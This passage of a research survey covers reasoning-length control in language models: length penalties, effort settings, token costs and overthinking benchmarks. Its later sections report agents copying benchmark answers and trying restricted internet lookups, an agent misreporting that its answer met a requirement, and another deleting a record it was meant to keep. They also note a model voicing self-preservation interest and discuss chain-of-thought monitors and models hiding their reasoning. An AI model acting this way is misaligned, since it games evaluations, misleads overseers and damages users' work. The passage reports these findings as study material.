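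On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter version finished within a 2,000-token budget 80% of the time and within a 4,000-token budget 95% of the time. Across MATH-500 and AMC 2023, it was about four points more accurate than the original model at the same budgets. The markers help a model finish on time, but they don't reduce the number of steps a hard problem needs. On AIME 2024, the version with markers showed no clear gain. It scored 16.3% against the original's 14.8% with 2,000 tokens, and both scored 28.9% with 10,000.

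### Removing credit only after the answer

A penalty on total length discourages both the reasoning that finds the answer and the checks that follow it. Dynamic rollout editing, which Wei and colleagues introduced in June 2026, discourages only the checks. They based the method on their argument that checks written after the answer get some of the credit for finding it.

For each rollout, the software first finds the point of answer emergence. That point may fall in the middle of a calculation, so the software tries each sentence ending after it in turn, adding the words "Final Answer" and letting the model finish. It cuts the chain at the first sentence ending where the model closes its thinking with the right answer. The model then writes its response again, and the software keeps the edited version only if that response is still right. For example, if a model works out that a walk takes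 204 minutes, writes "Wait" and works it out again, the edited version can end after the model first reaches 204.

The original and the edited version are then scored in the same GRPO group. A right answer with an accepted edit scores 1, a right answer without one scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1. Both versions share the reasoning that led to the answer. Training skips that part of the original, because the original's lower score would otherwise penalize useful steps too. A change to GRPO's clipping lets the model learn from the edited ending, which it would rarely have written on its own.

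Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and averaged the results over three AIME exams, GPQA and a set of programming problems:

| Model | Thinking tokens: before / GRPO / editing | Accuracy: before / GRPO / editing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 / 16,739 / 12,545 | 71.8% / 71.5% / 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 / 13,365 / 10,572 | 63.6% / 63.2% / 63.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,572 / 13,238 / 10,979 | 80.8% / 78.7% / 79.8% |

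The method saved 22% to 28% of the tokens, and on a sample of AIME problems most of the saving came from reasoning after the answer first appeared. The largest model lost one point of accuracy, but it lost two under ordinary GRPO, so the loss may come from the training questions rather than the editing. DECS, a method presented as a talk at ICLR 2026, also removes credit only from reasoning after the answer.

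Editing works only where a program can recognize the right answer partway through a chain. The savings were also smaller outside mathematics, at 8% to 17% on the programming problems compared with 22% to 32% on AIME. The editor uses an answer key that the model won't have once deployed, so the model can learn to stop at an answer that looks finished, but not to stop only at right ones. Wrong rollouts still score −1, which should preserve some checking.

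### Several levels in one model

In a third stage of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues trained their trillion-parameter model, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, to reason at three levels of effort. They sorted the training questions into three tiers by difficulty and gave each tier its own system prompt and a cap of 4,000, 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. They truncated rollouts that exceeded the cap. After training, the user, rather than the model, judges how hard a question is and picks the level through the system prompt.

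The last row of the table shows the model before this stage. Tang and colleagues extended the model's context window to twice its trained length for both that row and the high level.

| Level | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% | 70.8% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 72.7% |
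| Before this stage | not given | 93.2% | 81.0% | 75.5% |

Going from the low level to medium multiplies the tokens by 3.4 and adds 22 points on AIME 2026. Going from medium to high multiplies them by another 2.6 and adds 0.6 points on AIME, but over four on HMMT, a harder contest. Judged by AIME alone, the extra tokens at the high level would seem nearly all wasted.

The high level scored below the earlier model on all seven mathematics tests, by an average of 2.6 points. Tang and colleagues attribute the loss to a lack of good training questions that need very long reasoning, and to training on short answers, which they say lowered the high level's scores. They didn't test these explanations separately. Training a model with only the high level would show how much of the loss comes from putting three levels in one model.

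### Whether shorter reasoning is free

Many of these papers claim large cuts in length with little or no loss of accuracy. The claim is strongest for small distilled models on mathematics, compared with themselves before training, but this is also where it is easiest to satisfy. Such models improve under almost any reinforcement learning, so a model that only holds its accuracy steady while its reasoning gets shorter may have missed a gain in accuracy. In Li and colleagues' runs, that gain was 11 points on AIME. A fair test would give a second copy of the model the same training without the length term, as Arora and Zanette, Li and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all did.

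Models that have already had reinforcement learning tend to lose some accuracy. QwQ-32B lost three points on average with ThinkPrune, and Ring-2.5-1T-Zero lost about as much with the effort tiers. *Correct, Concise and Complete* reports more encouraging results for models including Qwen3-32B. After training only on mathematics, they gave shorter answers on science, common-sense, programming and long-context tasks with minimal loss of accuracy.

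Outside mathematics, some apparent successes are weak evidence that models can use fewer tokens without losing accuracy. Hou and colleagues report that pruning cut their distilled model's answers on GPQA from 10,072 tokens to 4,639 while accuracy went from 32.7% to 34.2%. But GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. A model that close to chance has little accuracy to lose, and its long chains evidently helped little even before pruning.

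The programming results are better evidence, because Li and colleagues trained on programming problems as well as testing on them. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained with GR3 scored 41.6% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 42.4% for the version trained with ordinary GRPO, and used about 30% fewer tokens. On a second programming benchmark, the GR3 version scored 0.2 points lower and used less than half as many tokens.

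They also trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, on general chat, using a scoring model's ratings as the reward. Ordinary GRPO raised its Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the length of its responses, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Much of that extra length probably served to get higher ratings from the scoring model, which is a different problem from surplus reasoning. GR3 raised the score to 92.8 with responses of 1,178 tokens. It needed an α about 250 times smaller than the one for mathematics, so developers can't simply reuse a penalty from one kind of task on another.

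None of these comparisons covers long tasks in which a model uses tools and acts on the results. An early mistake in such a task can ruin all the later steps, whereas a skipped check on a contest problem can cause only one wrong answer. A penalty tuned on contest problems could therefore remove checks that long tasks need.

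## How effort settings work in deployed models

Companies that sell access to reasoning models let customers partly control how long a model reasons by sending an effort setting, such as low or high, with each request. One trained model can then serve both people who want a quick reply and people who will wait and pay for longer reasoning. But customers have to pick a level before they know how hard the task is for the model, and they rarely find out afterwards whether a lower level would have been enough.

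### Who controls the length

In late November 2026, OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models listed seven levels of reasoning effort: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most models support only some of them. The GPT-5.6 family supports all but minimal, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company recommends for most reasoning work, doesn't support the none level. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol default to medium. At any given level, the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks. OpenAI advises customers to use xhigh only when their own tests show a clear benefit.

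Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max. Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". It affects everything the model writes, including its calls to outside tools. Within a level, the model determines how much to think, and sometimes whether to think at all. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, almost always thinks at high, and always thinks at max. The same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5.

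Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also has effort levels, and benchmark researchers have run it at low, medium and high. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has downloadable weights, offers low, high and max. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, always reasons and defaults to max, according to the hosting company Tinfoil. A customer who doesn't choose a level therefore gets Kimi K3.1 Pro's highest level of reasoning, but only a moderate amount from GPT-6.1 Sol.

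Customers can also cap total tokens. OpenAI's cap covers hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer, so a model can reach the cap before writing any of the answer, and the customer still pays. OpenAI suggests allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first.

A *router* picks a model or an effort level for each request, instead of the customer. Like the routing rules tested on open models, it bases its choice only on the request.

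### How developers train the levels

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the published methods, all of which come from open-weight models. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt. DeepSeek trained several specialist models with different length penalties and context windows, then distilled them into DeepSeek-V4. Moonshot AI penalized Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling a numerical effort value during reinforcement learning and penalized it for each token. With Qwen3, software stops the reasoning when it reaches the thinking budget.

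When training penalizes each token, an effort level can set the size of the penalty, with higher effort meaning a smaller one. In the earlier example of a 700-token check that rarely helps, a penalty of 0.00001 per token was enough to make stopping better, but with a tenth of that, training would favor the check. A model trained this way would do more marginal checking at higher effort, on easy questions as well as hard ones.

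As Sun and colleagues point out, nothing in such training guarantees that a higher level will solve every task that a lower level solves.

### Tasks lost at higher effort

Sun and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on eight models: three versions of GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna, from most to least capable), Claude Sonnet 5, and the open-weight models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They varied the effort level and kept the tasks and prompts the same. Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA, consist of single questions. In the other two, the model works as an *agent*, taking many steps and acting on the results. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, and the researchers used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, in which the model repairs real software projects.

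The table shows the percentage of attempts or tasks that GPT-5.6-sol got right. The corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro removes a leak of the answers.

| Benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPQA | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original | 65.9 | 61.4 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.3 |
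| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

On the single questions, low effort already gave most of the improvement from reasoning. Weaker models gained more from higher effort. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, scored 76% on AIME at low and 97% at xhigh.

Averages like these hide tasks that a model solves at one effort level and fails at a higher one. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73. A model can also lose tasks when its total rises. On GPQA, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low. On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed at least one task at its highest level that it had solved at its lowest.

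### How much of the loss is chance

The researchers could afford only one run per agent task at each level, and a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next at the same settings. If GPT-5.6-sol had a 50% chance of passing 26 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and always got the same result on the rest, two runs at the same level would differ on 13 tasks on average, the same number that changed between high and xhigh. Eight of those changes were losses and five were gains, but a split at least that uneven would happen 58% of the time if losses and gains were equally likely. So this result gives no good reason to think that xhigh is worse than high.

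Sun and colleagues largely accept this. They write that the reversals occur at rates comparable to chance, and they describe them as observed reversals, not as established declines in a model's ability. As a check, they analyzed published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four runs at the higher one. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh.

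Running each task four times reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove it. If a model has a 30% chance of passing a task on each run, it fails all four runs 24% of the time. Two sets of four runs at the same effort level would show a "loss" on about 18% of such tasks. Claude Sonnet 5's split of 12 to 7 would also be unsurprising if losses and gains were equally likely.

The researchers argue that the cause matters little to a user, who gets only one run and may fail a task that a lower effort level would have solved. That is true, but the user could equally fail it by running the lower level again. The data do rule out the idea that a higher level solves everything a lower one does and more, but they don't show that extra reasoning makes models worse at particular tasks. Where a real decline exists, Terminal-Bench's time limits could explain part of it, since slower runs are more likely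 to reach them.

### Higher bills for the same result

The evidence on cost is stronger because it doesn't depend on a few tasks switching between solved and unsolved. Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so a higher level couldn't add successes. On Terminal-Bench, running GPT-5.6-sol on these tasks cost 2.5 times as much at xhigh as at low, and running Claude Sonnet 5 cost three times as much. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. The largest increase for any model and benchmark was 42-fold. In the DeepSWE runs, average cost rose with each step up in effort for all five models tested.

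Much of the extra cost in agent work comes from taking more steps rather than thinking longer within each step. An agent usually reprocesses its whole history with each model call. If every call adds 1,000 tokens to the history, 15 calls process 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 15,000 = 120,000 tokens, and 28 calls process 406,000, or 3.4 times as many. GPT-5.6-sol's figures on SWE-Bench Pro are close to this, with calls per task rising from 14.7 to 28.4 and input charges from $0.17 to $0.60. In the DeepSWE runs, reasoning tokens made up at most 15% of the cost, so a length penalty on the chain of thought alone would leave most of the cost in place.

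Switching reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort setting, it averaged 21.5 calls at "none" and 5.4 at "low", and the "none" runs cost 4.6 times as much. The model apparently used more trial and error in place of reasoning.

With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 57% at low effort and 75% at xhigh. The researchers turned thinking off without choosing an effort level, so Anthropic's default of high presumably still applied to the model's tool calls and other output, and "none" is not a step below low for this model. If so, the comparison suggests that effort affects an agent's work through more than its chain of thought.

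Estimates of waste based on the always-solved tasks may be too high. With one run per level, a task that a model passes 60% of the time at low effort and 95% at xhigh will often count as always solved. The extra spending on such a task makes success more likely, but one success at each level can't show that.

### Changes in how agents work

Agents also worked differently at higher effort. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks contain the project's later history, including the official repair. GPT-5.6-sol read that repair on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. On one task, with reasoning off, the model fixed the fault from its description in 15 calls for $0.19. At xhigh, it did similar work, then found the official repair, copied it over its own, and confirmed that the files matched. This took 27 calls and cost $1.00 in total.

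When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, GPT-5.6-sol still tried to look up the answer online on 68% of tasks at xhigh, compared with 9% at low. It had scored 16 points higher at xhigh than at low in the original version, but both levels scored 59.1% in the corrected one. With only 44 tasks, the comparison could miss a real gain of several points. Kimi K3 still improved from 55% at low to 70% at max. But much of GPT-5.6-sol's original gain may have come from better searching for the answer rather than better problem-solving.

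Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs and counted those in which an agent planned a check, ran one or confirmed a result. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest levels, the average count rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both, it rose from 4.3 to 5.5. Because both groups include only tasks whose result stayed the same, they can't show whether the extra checks helped. Two individual tasks are more informative, because a higher-effort run failed each one and a lower-effort run passed. On one, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's test rejected it. On the other, GLM-5.2 did more checking at max than at a lower level, yet rewrote a project's history and deleted a record it needed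 to preserve.

### Choosing a level for each task

If no single effort level suits every task, the model might choose the level itself. Sun and colleagues had each model predict, from the task description, the lowest level that would work. This "self-routing" did no better overall than assigning levels at random. It is evidently hard to tell how much reasoning a task needs before starting it, and a router faces the same problem.

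A more successful method starts at the lowest reasoning level and, if an outside check rejects the result, tries once more at the highest. It solved at least as many tasks as the highest level alone for every model and benchmark, but this was guaranteed because a task counted as solved if either run solved it. The real finding is that half of the models saved at least 25% on AIME and 41% on GPQA, although four of the eight cost more on Terminal-Bench.

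A fairer comparison gives every policy a second attempt. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6-sol solved 60% of tasks with up to two low-effort attempts, at $1.69 per task. A low-effort attempt followed by one at xhigh solved 77% for $3.80, and up to two attempts at xhigh solved 80% for $6.04. Starting at low effort therefore solved three percentage points fewer tasks than using xhigh for both attempts, but cost over a third less. The method needs a reliable way to check answers, as sampling does when the right answer isn't the most common one.

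### List prices and actual bills

Customers who pick a model for its lower price per token may not save money, because that model may use far more tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the total cost of eight reasoning models on twelve sets of tasks. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash cost 38% more than GPT-5.4 to run across all the tasks, although its list price was 80% lower.

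The 32% comes from the May 2026 revision, which includes agent tasks. The first version, in March, covered nine sets of tasks without multi-step agents and found reversals in 22% of comparisons. It traced most of them to thinking tokens. Excluding the cost of those tokens reduced the number of reversals by 70%. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both correctly answered an AIME question about a lottery, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Gemini's price per output token was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's, but its answer cost about two and a half times as much.

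The comparison did not match the models for accuracy or effort. In the March version, GPT-5.2 ran at high effort, GPT-5 Mini at medium, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking. In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 despite a lower list price, but Gemini was thinking at length and Haiku hardly at all. The study shows that list prices predict actual costs poorly, which is a problem for any router that relies on them. It does not show how much of the extra thinking was unnecessary.

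Even for one model on one question, the number of thinking tokens is hard to predict. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran each of 60 AIME questions six times on three models, without changing the effort setting between runs. The longest run of a question used up to 9.7 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest for GPT-5 Mini, up to 2.9 times for GPT-5.2, and up to 2.0 times for Gemini 3 Flash. A customer who tries two effort levels once each on one question could easily mistake this variation for the effect of the level.

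### Where more effort helps

Benchmarks from late 2026 differ on the value of higher effort, partly because they test different kinds of work. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 210 data-analysis tasks at a simulated food-delivery company, such as forecasting costs or finding fraudulent accounts. The GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 15 points from medium to high and another 11 from high to xhigh. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max improved from low to medium but showed no detectable gain above medium.

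*LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three models on 36 tasks in the video game *League of Legends*, which keeps running while a model thinks, so a target may have moved by the time a slow response arrives. None of the models did better at high effort than at low. From low to high effort, GPT-6 Astra's average response time rose from 7.5 to 16.7 seconds, and its average number of responses per task fell from 44 to 27.

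*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang et al., 2026) shows models a series of images from inside a physical apparatus and asks which outside controls caused the changes. On the same 200 questions, higher effort helped GPT-6.1 Sol but hurt Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Benchmark and measure | Model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argo-Bench, average score out of 100 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
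| LOLPlay, tasks completed | GPT-6 Astra | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% | – |
| LOLPlay, tasks completed | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 11.1% | 11.1% | – |
| CaveBench, six-step questions right | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.5% | – | 74.0% | – |
| CaveBench, six-step questions right | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5% | – | 8.0% | – |

GPT-6.1 Sol appears in all three studies. More effort helped it on data analysis and physical reasoning, where the task pauses until the model answers, but not in the game. This suggests that the value of effort depends on the task as well as the model. However, the evidence that more effort lowered performance in the game is weak. GPT-6 Astra fell from nine tasks to six and GPT-6.1 Sol from five to four, with one run each.

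Gemini's drop on CaveBench, from 31 correct answers to 16, is harder to attribute to chance. Lin and colleagues suggest that longer deliberation can lead the model to use more details of the images without interpreting them correctly. But they kept the initial limit on output tokens the same at both effort levels, so longer reasoning may have left less room for an answer. In some cases they asked for a completed answer, which should have reduced this problem.

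Argo-Bench also ran each task only once per setting, but its larger number of tasks makes the big gains convincing. These gains are also evidence that not all long reasoning is unnecessary. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 17 points from low to medium effort, far more than GPT-5.6-sol gained from extra effort on AIME, where it already scored 97% at low effort.

### What outsiders cannot see

Sun and colleagues compare reasoning effort to what economists call a *credence good*, a service whose buyer can't judge how much of it was necessary even after seeing the result. A car owner who pays for three new parts may know that the car now runs but not whether it needed all three. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens a response used and bills for them as output, but its API does not return their text. Customers can therefore see that a response used 10,000 reasoning tokens, but not whether the model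 had reached the answer after 500.

Without that text, outsiders can't use most of the methods used to measure surplus in open models. They can still compare effort levels on the same tasks, which fairly tests what the setting changes but doesn't show why the model writes as much as it does. Tomitsuka and colleagues note that results from commercial services may also drift as companies update the models.

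Four of the models in Sun and colleagues' study have downloadable weights, so researchers could examine their chains of thought at each effort level to see whether the tokens added at max come before or after the right answer. They can't determine this from token counts and success rates alone. If most of the added tokens come after the right answer on easy tasks but before it on hard ones, the max setting mainly adds checking on the tasks where the model needs it least.

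## How thinking length affects conduct and oversight

Accuracy and token counts leave out several effects of thinking length. A model that saves tokens on easy questions may also give up too soon on hard ones, and a benchmark with only one kind of question won't show both effects. The amount of reasoning may also change how a model behaves, such as whether an agent runs a test before declaring a bug fixed, or whether an answer relies on a stereotype. People and monitoring software can also read the chain of thought to learn why a model is about to do something.

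### Easy and hard questions in one score

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests for both overthinking and underthinking. The easy half has 1,327 short general questions from 72 fields, such as the length in centimeters of a one-meter steel rod, and 133 problems from the two easiest levels of MATH. A language model wrote the general questions, and the researchers kept only those on which eight further attempts all matched the original answer. The hard half has 550 puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a maze, and 60 contest problems. For this half, the researchers chose types of task on which a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with thinking on beat a 235-billion-parameter one with thinking off by more than ten points.

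The score on the hard half is plain accuracy. On the easy half, a wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer after k thinking tokens effectively earns

$$\max\left(1-\frac{k}{1000},\,0\right)$$

so a right answer after 200 tokens is worth 0.8 and one after 1,500 is worth nothing. If a is the average on the easy half and b the accuracy on the hard half, the combined score is 2ab/(a + b), which stays close to the lower of the two.

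| Model | Thinking tokens, easy half | Score, easy half | Accuracy, hard half | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9% | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5% | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| o3 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |

GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better than Qwen3-235B on the hard half, and it used less than a tenth as much thinking on the easy half. A model evidently doesn't need to reason at length about steel rods to be able to solve hard puzzles.

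The combined score depends heavily on the choice of a 1,000-token limit. Under that limit, Qwen3-235B scores lower with thinking on than off, although thinking nearly triples its accuracy on the hard half. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, its easy score with thinking on would be roughly 66 and its combined score about 60, almost twice its combined score with thinking off. The measure also counts only thinking tokens, so a model with thinking off can write a long worked solution without penalty.

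Aggarwal and colleagues then tested published methods for shortening reasoning, in six combinations of model and method. Five lowered accuracy on the hard half, by 1 to 13 points. The largest loss came from L1's token budgets, which cut Qwen3-8B's thinking on easy questions by 45% but lowered its accuracy on the hard half from 47.7% to 34.6%. The exception was AdaptThink, which trains a model to choose between thinking and answering directly. It cut a distilled 7-billion-parameter model's thinking on easy questions by 82%, and accuracy on the hard half rose by 1.8 points. Changes of one or two points could easily be chance, since just 60 contest problems make up half of the hard score. Still, the results suggest that a method can reduce overthinking without causing much underthinking if it lets the model treat easy and hard questions differently.

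Adding "don't overthink" to the prompt shortened Qwen3 models' thinking on easy questions by 23% with no loss of accuracy there, but lowered accuracy on the hard half by about one point.

Models seem to judge difficulty partly by superficial features. Each irrelevant option the researchers added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens, and questions with numerical answers drew more thinking even when they asked for a simple fact. Models can also misjudge by thinking too little. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which models thought more as puzzles became more complex, but beyond some point thought less, even though they had tokens left.

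The benchmark's 33 models date from 2025 or earlier. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) offers some newer evidence that the trade-off is avoidable. Its trained model skipped thinking on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 questions and thought more often on AIME. It outperformed the original model, both with and without thinking, at every difficulty level of MATH-500. Waste still differs greatly between models. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues found that 41% to 74% of thinking tokens came after the point of highest accuracy across six open models.

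### Agents that plan instead of acting

An agent can get information by acting, so reasoning about what a test would show is a poor substitute for running it. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It defines overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should seek or use feedback. This covers three behaviors: making elaborate plans with little progress, issuing several actions that depend on one another without waiting for results, and ending the task based on a predicted result without checking it.

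Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 3,908 runs from 0 to 10 for these behaviors, without information on whether the repair had worked. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of four human experts on 20 runs. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Each additional point was associated with a drop in the share of issues solved of about 8 percentage points for reasoning models and about 16 for other models.

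This correlation is across models, and weaker models may both overthink more and fail more. Cuadron and colleagues found that smaller models did tend to have higher overthinking scores. Comparing attempts at the same issue gives more convincing evidence. OpenAI's o1 at low effort solved 21.0% of issues in one attempt. When the researchers ran it twice and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3% for $800, compared with 29.1% for one high-effort attempt at $1,400. The score therefore helps to pick out good attempts. But it also penalizes agents for quitting without running a test, so it may simply be detecting careless work, as any decent scorer in best-of-N sampling would.

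The study is weak evidence about thinking length. By its measure, o1 overthought slightly more at low effort (2.8) than at high effort (2.4), even though it used fewer reasoning tokens. One of the three behaviors the study counts as overthinking, stopping before checking, is closer to underthinking. Results also depended heavily on how the agent gave commands. When high-effort o1 could use a built-in interface for calling tools, its overthinking score fell to 1.05 and it solved 47.7% of issues.

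### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which models do worse as they reason longer. One question is how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with a 61% probability that they belong to particular varieties. The answer is two. Claude models became more distracted by the irrelevant details as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's models were less distracted but tended to apply memorized solutions to questions that resembled famous problems. In another task, models predicted students' grades from data on their habits. With longer reasoning, some models shifted from the sensible assumption that study time matters most to relying on less informative features, though worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

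Gema and colleagues also asked models for their views on matters such as being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned longer. Such answers are a reason to test models at several thinking lengths, but they don't show how a model would act. The researchers designed their tasks to expose failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

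Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, claim that extended reasoning causes failure on tasks where a model must track an exact state through many steps, such as rearranging a row of numbered items. In their model, the error rate is $\epsilon_0$ at the start and rises by a fixed amount g with every step, so the chance of no error in m steps is at most

$$\exp\left(-m\,\epsilon_0-\frac{g\,m(m+1)}{2}\right)$$

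If the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, the predicted accuracy is about 78% for 10 steps and 34% for 30, which matches GPT-4o's measured accuracy. If the error rate stayed at 2%, the predicted accuracy for 30 steps would be 55%.

But m here is the number of steps the puzzle needs, so the accuracy curve shows that longer puzzles are harder. It provides little evidence about whether a model should reason less on a given puzzle. When Guo and colleagues prompted models to reason at greater length, accuracy rose by 0.8 points, so the extra reasoning did not appear to hurt. Their results support handing such steps to a program. Models that could use tools solved 76% to 94% of the permutation puzzles, compared with 17% to 42% for written reasoning alone.

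### Wavering and biased answers

In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for features of a chain of thought that predict a biased answer. They used BBQ, a multiple-choice test whose questions involve people from different social groups and include "unknown" as an option. In many questions, the text gives too little information to choose a person, so "unknown" is right. The researchers counted an answer as biased only if it was wrong and matched the stereotype the question targets. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B gave such answers only 0.72% of the time.

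A judge model labeled each chain for several behaviors. It marked a chain as overthinking if it showed excessive doubt, for example by returning to the same options more than three times. This label was the strongest predictor of a biased answer. Because chains with the label averaged 885 tokens and the others 378, Ramineni and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling for length. Chains labeled as overthinking still had 2.47 times the odds of a biased answer. An increase of that size would raise a 0.7% chance to about 1.7%.

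Before the analysis included length, the figure was nearly 8, so length accounts for much of the original association. Longer chains also independently predicted biased answers. The remaining association suggests that repeated wavering is a warning sign even after accounting for length, but wavering may not cause the bias. The analysis controlled for the prompt, the model, the social category and whether the text gave enough information, but some individual questions may be confusing enough to produce both wavering and a stereotyped guess.

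By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B gave fewer biased answers at medium effort than at low effort. Its chains were very short, averaging 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low effort, where more than half were empty. The judge found no overthinking at either level, but the share of chains that acknowledged a risk of bias rose from 1.5% at low effort to 7.1% at medium. A little reasoning may help a model recognize a stereotype, while long indecision is associated with biased answers. The two findings come from different models, so they don't show which length is best.

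### Where more thinking improves conduct

More reasoning can also help a model follow rules, because the model can check a request against those rules before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes training models to recall written safety rules and reason about them, and reports that the trained models refused harmful requests more reliably while refusing fewer harmless ones. Because the method combines special training with reasoning, the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, also at OpenAI, varied the amount of thinking directly in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). More thinking made o1 models harder to manipulate in many of their tests, with some important exceptions.

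Hu and colleagues cite work showing that more test-time computation doesn't reliably make answers more factual. Thinking longer can let a model check a request against a rule it knows, but it can't recover a fact the model never learned.

Shortening the chain might remove the back-and-forth reasoning that precedes some biased answers, or the step that identifies a request as breaking a rule. A developer who tunes a length penalty on mathematics would not see these effects.

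### What a monitor can learn from longer reasoning

A *monitor* is a person or program, often another language model, that watches an AI system for misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that reading the system's chain of thought can work far better than watching only its actions and outputs. An action may look harmless until the monitor reads the reason for it.

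The company's December 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability* measures how well this works. Its score multiplies the share of misbehavior the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it passes. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehavior and passes 80% of innocent cases scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. The researchers varied the models' reasoning effort and found that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. They also found that a smaller model at higher effort can match a larger model at lower effort and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computation. Reinforcement learning at the scale they studied did not materially reduce monitorability.

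These results concern how much reasoning a model needs to write, or does write, at each effort level, and don't imply that every token helps a monitor. Extra reasoning helps when it puts more of the model's decision into words, but not when it repeats something already established, such as a thirteenth proof that 2 + 3 = 5.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models have surprisingly little control over the content of their chains of thought when told to change it. This is reassuring, since a model with more control might be able to hide its reasons. Control grew with model size but fell with more post-training and more thinking. However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. The two results on training are hard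 to reconcile without matching the models and the kinds of training.

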